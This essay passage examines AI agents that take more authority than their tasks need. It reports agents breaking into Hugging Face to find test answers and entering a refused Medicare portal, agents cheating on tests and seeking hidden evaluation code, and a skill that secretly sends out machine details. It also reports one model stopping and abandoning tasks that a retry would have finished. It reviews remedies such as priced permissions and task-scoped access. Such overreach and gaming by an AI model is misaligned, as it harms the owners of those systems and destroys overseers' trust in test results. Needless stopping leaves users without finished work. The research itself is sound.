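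Accounts of the other Australian sites don't fully agree. In September, Marles described the agents' contact with three of them, including the institute, as apparently normal and limited to public information. Transluce and the later timeline both describe failed attempts to get more from the institute. Those attempts to break in weren't normal use, though Marles may well have been right that the agents obtained only public information.

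In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee that the company now monitored its models in real time during tests. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026), he said this had allowed it to report another case of improper access to the New South Wales government within 48 hours. The federal government has since accepted a review's recommendations, including mandatory reporting of such incidents, but its announcement gave no deadlines or penalties.

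A more serious incident followed in July, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for the test's solutions. Because the agents' goal was defined by their score, the solutions were the most valuable information they could find (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

### More power than the task needs

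Incidents reveal little about how often agents overreach, because nobody knows how many agents faced a similar choice and behaved properly. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measured a milder form of overreach under controlled conditions, testing whether an agent with permission to use all its tools uses a more powerful one than it needs. To answer a question about a meeting, for example, an agent could read only the calendar or search a whole workspace that includes emails and files.

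The study used 544 scenarios, each with three narrow tools and three powerful ones. Any of the six could complete the task, so the agent never needed a powerful one. The narrow tools sometimes returned temporary errors, such as a lost connection. An agent counted as over-privileged if it used a powerful tool before trying all the narrow ones.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did so in 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 all stayed below 10%. Errors made the behavior more common. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one in 13 after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two. The same happened in the two-box problem when the permitted test broke down.

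Training models to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce over-privileged tool use. For Qwen2.5-7B, such training cut the score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but over-privileged tool use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. The requests in Yang and colleagues' scenarios were harmless, so the models had no reason to refuse them. Training aimed directly at tool choice worked better, reducing the rate of over-privileged tool use for Qwen3-8B to 27.0% with almost no loss on general tests.

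In October, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested simpler remedies in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* They ran the same 544 scenarios on eight models. In one condition, each tool's description stated whether the tool could read, write or administer, and rated its privilege from 1 to 10. In another, they instructed the agent to use the least powerful tool that would work and to retry at the same privilege level after an error. A third combined the two. A control added an irrelevant label, the tool's typical response time.

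In these runs, every narrow tool failed the first time the agent called it and worked the second time. These are the results for Qwen3.5-397B, one of the five larger models in the study:

| Condition | Powerful tool before trying all narrow ones | Powerful tool at any point | Task finished without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Irrelevant label | 42.5% | 78.7% | 19.5% |
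| Privileges shown | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

Showing privileges halved the first figure but barely changed the last. The model often tried each of the three narrow tools once before using the powerful one, instead of using it after one error. Yang and colleagues' measure doesn't count this as over-privileged, even though any of the narrow tools would have worked on a second attempt.

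The instruction had a larger effect than the privilege labels, but it also contained advice that the labels did not. An agent told to retry after an error will finish more of these tasks with narrow tools, whether or not it takes privilege into account. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the retry advice from any change in how the agent weighs privilege.

Combining the instruction with showing privileges raised the share of tasks finished without a powerful tool on seven of the eight models, though the instruction alone raised it more for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Showing privileges had mixed effects on other models. DeepSeek-v3.2 ended up using powerful tools in 71.3% of scenarios, up from 62.9%. Llama-3.1-8B used them less, but it finished only 45.2% of its tasks, down from 82.0%, partly because it called tools that didn't exist. Even in the best condition, five of the eight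 models finished less than a third of tasks without a powerful tool.

Both studies used simulated tools and errors, and many of the tasks involved changing records instead of looking something up, so the results are only indirect evidence about information-seeking. They do show that an agent can take more authority than a task requires.

### Other explanations

An agent that pursues its goal without considering harm to others would behave as these agents did, but the same behaviour could have other causes, which would require different remedies.

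One explanation is that the tasks were impossible. In the test behind the Hugging Face incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident, 93% were among those 198. OpenAI concludes that its agents rarely gave up, even when a task appeared to have no solution. Impossibility helps to explain when agents overreach, since they have the most to gain from a forbidden method when no permitted one works. It doesn't explain why they went on instead of reporting failure. That depends on what training rewards. If an honest "I couldn't do it" scores nothing, an agent has nothing to lose by trying a forbidden method.

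Much of the behaviour also depended on missing rules and safeguards. The test ran without the system prompt and other controls that OpenAI gives its public models. When the company later measured how often a model compromised infrastructure in the same kind of test, the production version of these controls could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. Models can also forget rules they have been given. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI changed one model's training after finding that it remembered instructions less reliably over long runs.

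Still, a missing rule doesn't fully explain the Medicare case. The portal had refused the agent's request, which was a clear enough sign that the agent had no permission.

Sometimes the fault was in the test itself. In an evaluation that the company Irregular ran, the models had to find hidden information in a simulated environment and had been told they had no internet access. But a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet, and one fictional target's name matched a real domain, according to OpenAI. An agent in this position may have a false belief about the situation rather than a goal that ignores other people. Suppose the agent with the two boxes counts the neighbour's loss of 5 in full but thinks there is only a 10% chance the cabinet belongs to anyone. It expects to cause a loss of 0.5, values the test at 2.5 and forces the lock.

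This explanation fits the searches for statistics less well, because those agents needed real data from real websites. But it can't be ruled out without a record of what those agents believed about their situation.

Cybersecurity tests also reward breaking into systems, so an agent taking one may only be overdoing what its designers asked for. But OpenAI's agents cheated on other tests too, including one involving a protein database and another involving a spreadsheet. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, who considers the cheating on these other tests more worrying because it suggests a cause more fundamental than the hacking tasks. The Medicare agent and those that Transluce traced had no hacking task either.

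A habit learned in training is harder to separate from goal pursuit. During one training run behind the model most responsible for the July incident, OpenAI found that agents increasingly looked for hidden files and evaluation code, and that training then reinforced this behavior. Such an agent may repeat what earned rewards before without estimating what the information is worth now. A task on which overreach could not improve the score would distinguish the two causes, because an agent that calculated well would stop overreaching and one acting from habit would continue.

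### Charging for harm

The most direct remedy for a harm the agent ignores is to include it in the agent's calculation. In the two-box problem, a penalty of 5 for forcing the lock makes the agent's choice match the combined interests of everyone affected. But the right penalty can be hard to determine. If the designer estimated the harm at 2, the agent would still gain 1 from the test and would take it. If the lock was already broken, a penalty of 5 would stop the agent from doing something harmless.

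A correct price can also fail to protect the victim. If the prize were 100 instead of 10, the test would be worth 30 and the agent would pay 5 to force the lock. This might be the best outcome overall, particularly if the neighbour received the money, but the neighbour would still have no right to refuse.

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose charging for authority instead of harm. The agent starts with a few permissions and can borrow more within limits its owner sets. It sees the price before choosing, pays from a budget that refills over time, and loses each borrowed permission when it expires. Prices are higher for more powerful permissions and rise with repeated requests.

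Prices also rise as the agent approaches a forbidden combination of capabilities. One such combination is handling untrusted content, accessing sensitive data, and being able to send data out or change things. Each may be safe alone, but an agent with all three could follow a malicious instruction on a web page and leak private files. Under the proposal, having one of the three multiplies prices by 1.5, having two multiplies them by 3, and the agent can't buy the third.

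Somebody in the organisation chooses these prices to discourage some actions more than others, not to estimate losses. Designers of earlier schemes for human employees found it hard to set a price for every task. Those employees had a reason to save their budgets, because running out could lead to an audit. An agent does not fear an audit, so software outside the agent has to enforce the budget. Nobody has yet shown how well the scheme works in practice.

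### Limiting access

A fixed limit doesn't depend on the size of the prize or on anything the agent calculates. If the agent cannot open the cabinet, the neighbour is safe even when the test is worth 30. The drawback is that one limit has to serve many tasks. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where programmers store code in repositories. One common kind of credential gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can reach. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools. But if the owner limits it to those two, it can't do the user's next job, which might be to fix a program that no longer builds.

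Limits also have to hold against an agent that looks for ways around them. OpenAI meant to keep its agents off the internet during the July tests, and the Medicare portal was supposed to keep its internal files private, but both limits failed. The Australian government's response included a request to move the portal's data from its outdated system to a better-protected one. The burden of such a move falls on the target rather than the agent's developer.

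Task-scoped permissions aim to give an agent the access each request needs and no more. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people download to extend an agent. In one real example, if a user asked for a chart of the past week's work sessions, the skill would also have the agent collect details about the computer and send them to an outside recipient.

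SkillScope maps the actions a skill can take and generates requests a user might plausibly make. For each request, it checks whether the user's words authorise a suspicious action. It also runs the skill again without that action to see whether the task still succeeds. If the action is unauthorised or unnecessary, SkillScope rewrites the skill so that the action is available only for tasks that call for it.

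Wu and colleagues found over-privileged behaviour in 6,590 of 68,312 skills. In their test of the rewritten skills, over-privileged actions fell by 88.56%, and the skills still completed every legitimate task. The method requires many trial runs, and its results depend on correctly inferring a request's limits from a sentence or two. It is easier to apply to a skill with a declared purpose than to an open-ended search, where neither the user nor the agent knows in advance which sources the answer will require.

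### Stopping to ask

An agent can also stop at the limit of its authority and ask before going further. OpenAI is expanding training that rewards models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This training targets the point where the agents in these cases went wrong, when the permitted routes had failed.

The most obvious drawback of stopping is unfinished work. In the experiment by Parkinson and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually tried each narrow tool once, received three errors, then stopped and reported the failure. It often added that it had deliberately avoided the powerful tools. It completed only 19.9% of tasks, although trying again would have worked. Telling it to retry at the same level raised this to 32.0%. An agent that stops safely still has to judge whether it has run out of permitted options or has met a temporary fault.

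Asking also takes up people's time, which an agent can weigh as it would for any other question to a user. But people may also approve requests for permission without looking at them. A company that sells a coding agent reports that users approved 93% of the agent's requests, according to Parkinson and colleagues. If people approved that share without looking, asking before forcing the lock would reduce the average net loss only from 2 to 1.86. Most of the requests may have deserved approval, though, so the figure doesn't show that users approve carelessly. Finding out would require a test that includes requests that clearly don't deserve approval.

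Even a careful user can approve only what they have the authority to approve. A person who wants figures on medicine spending can let an agent search their own files, but only Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, can give it permission to enter its government portal.
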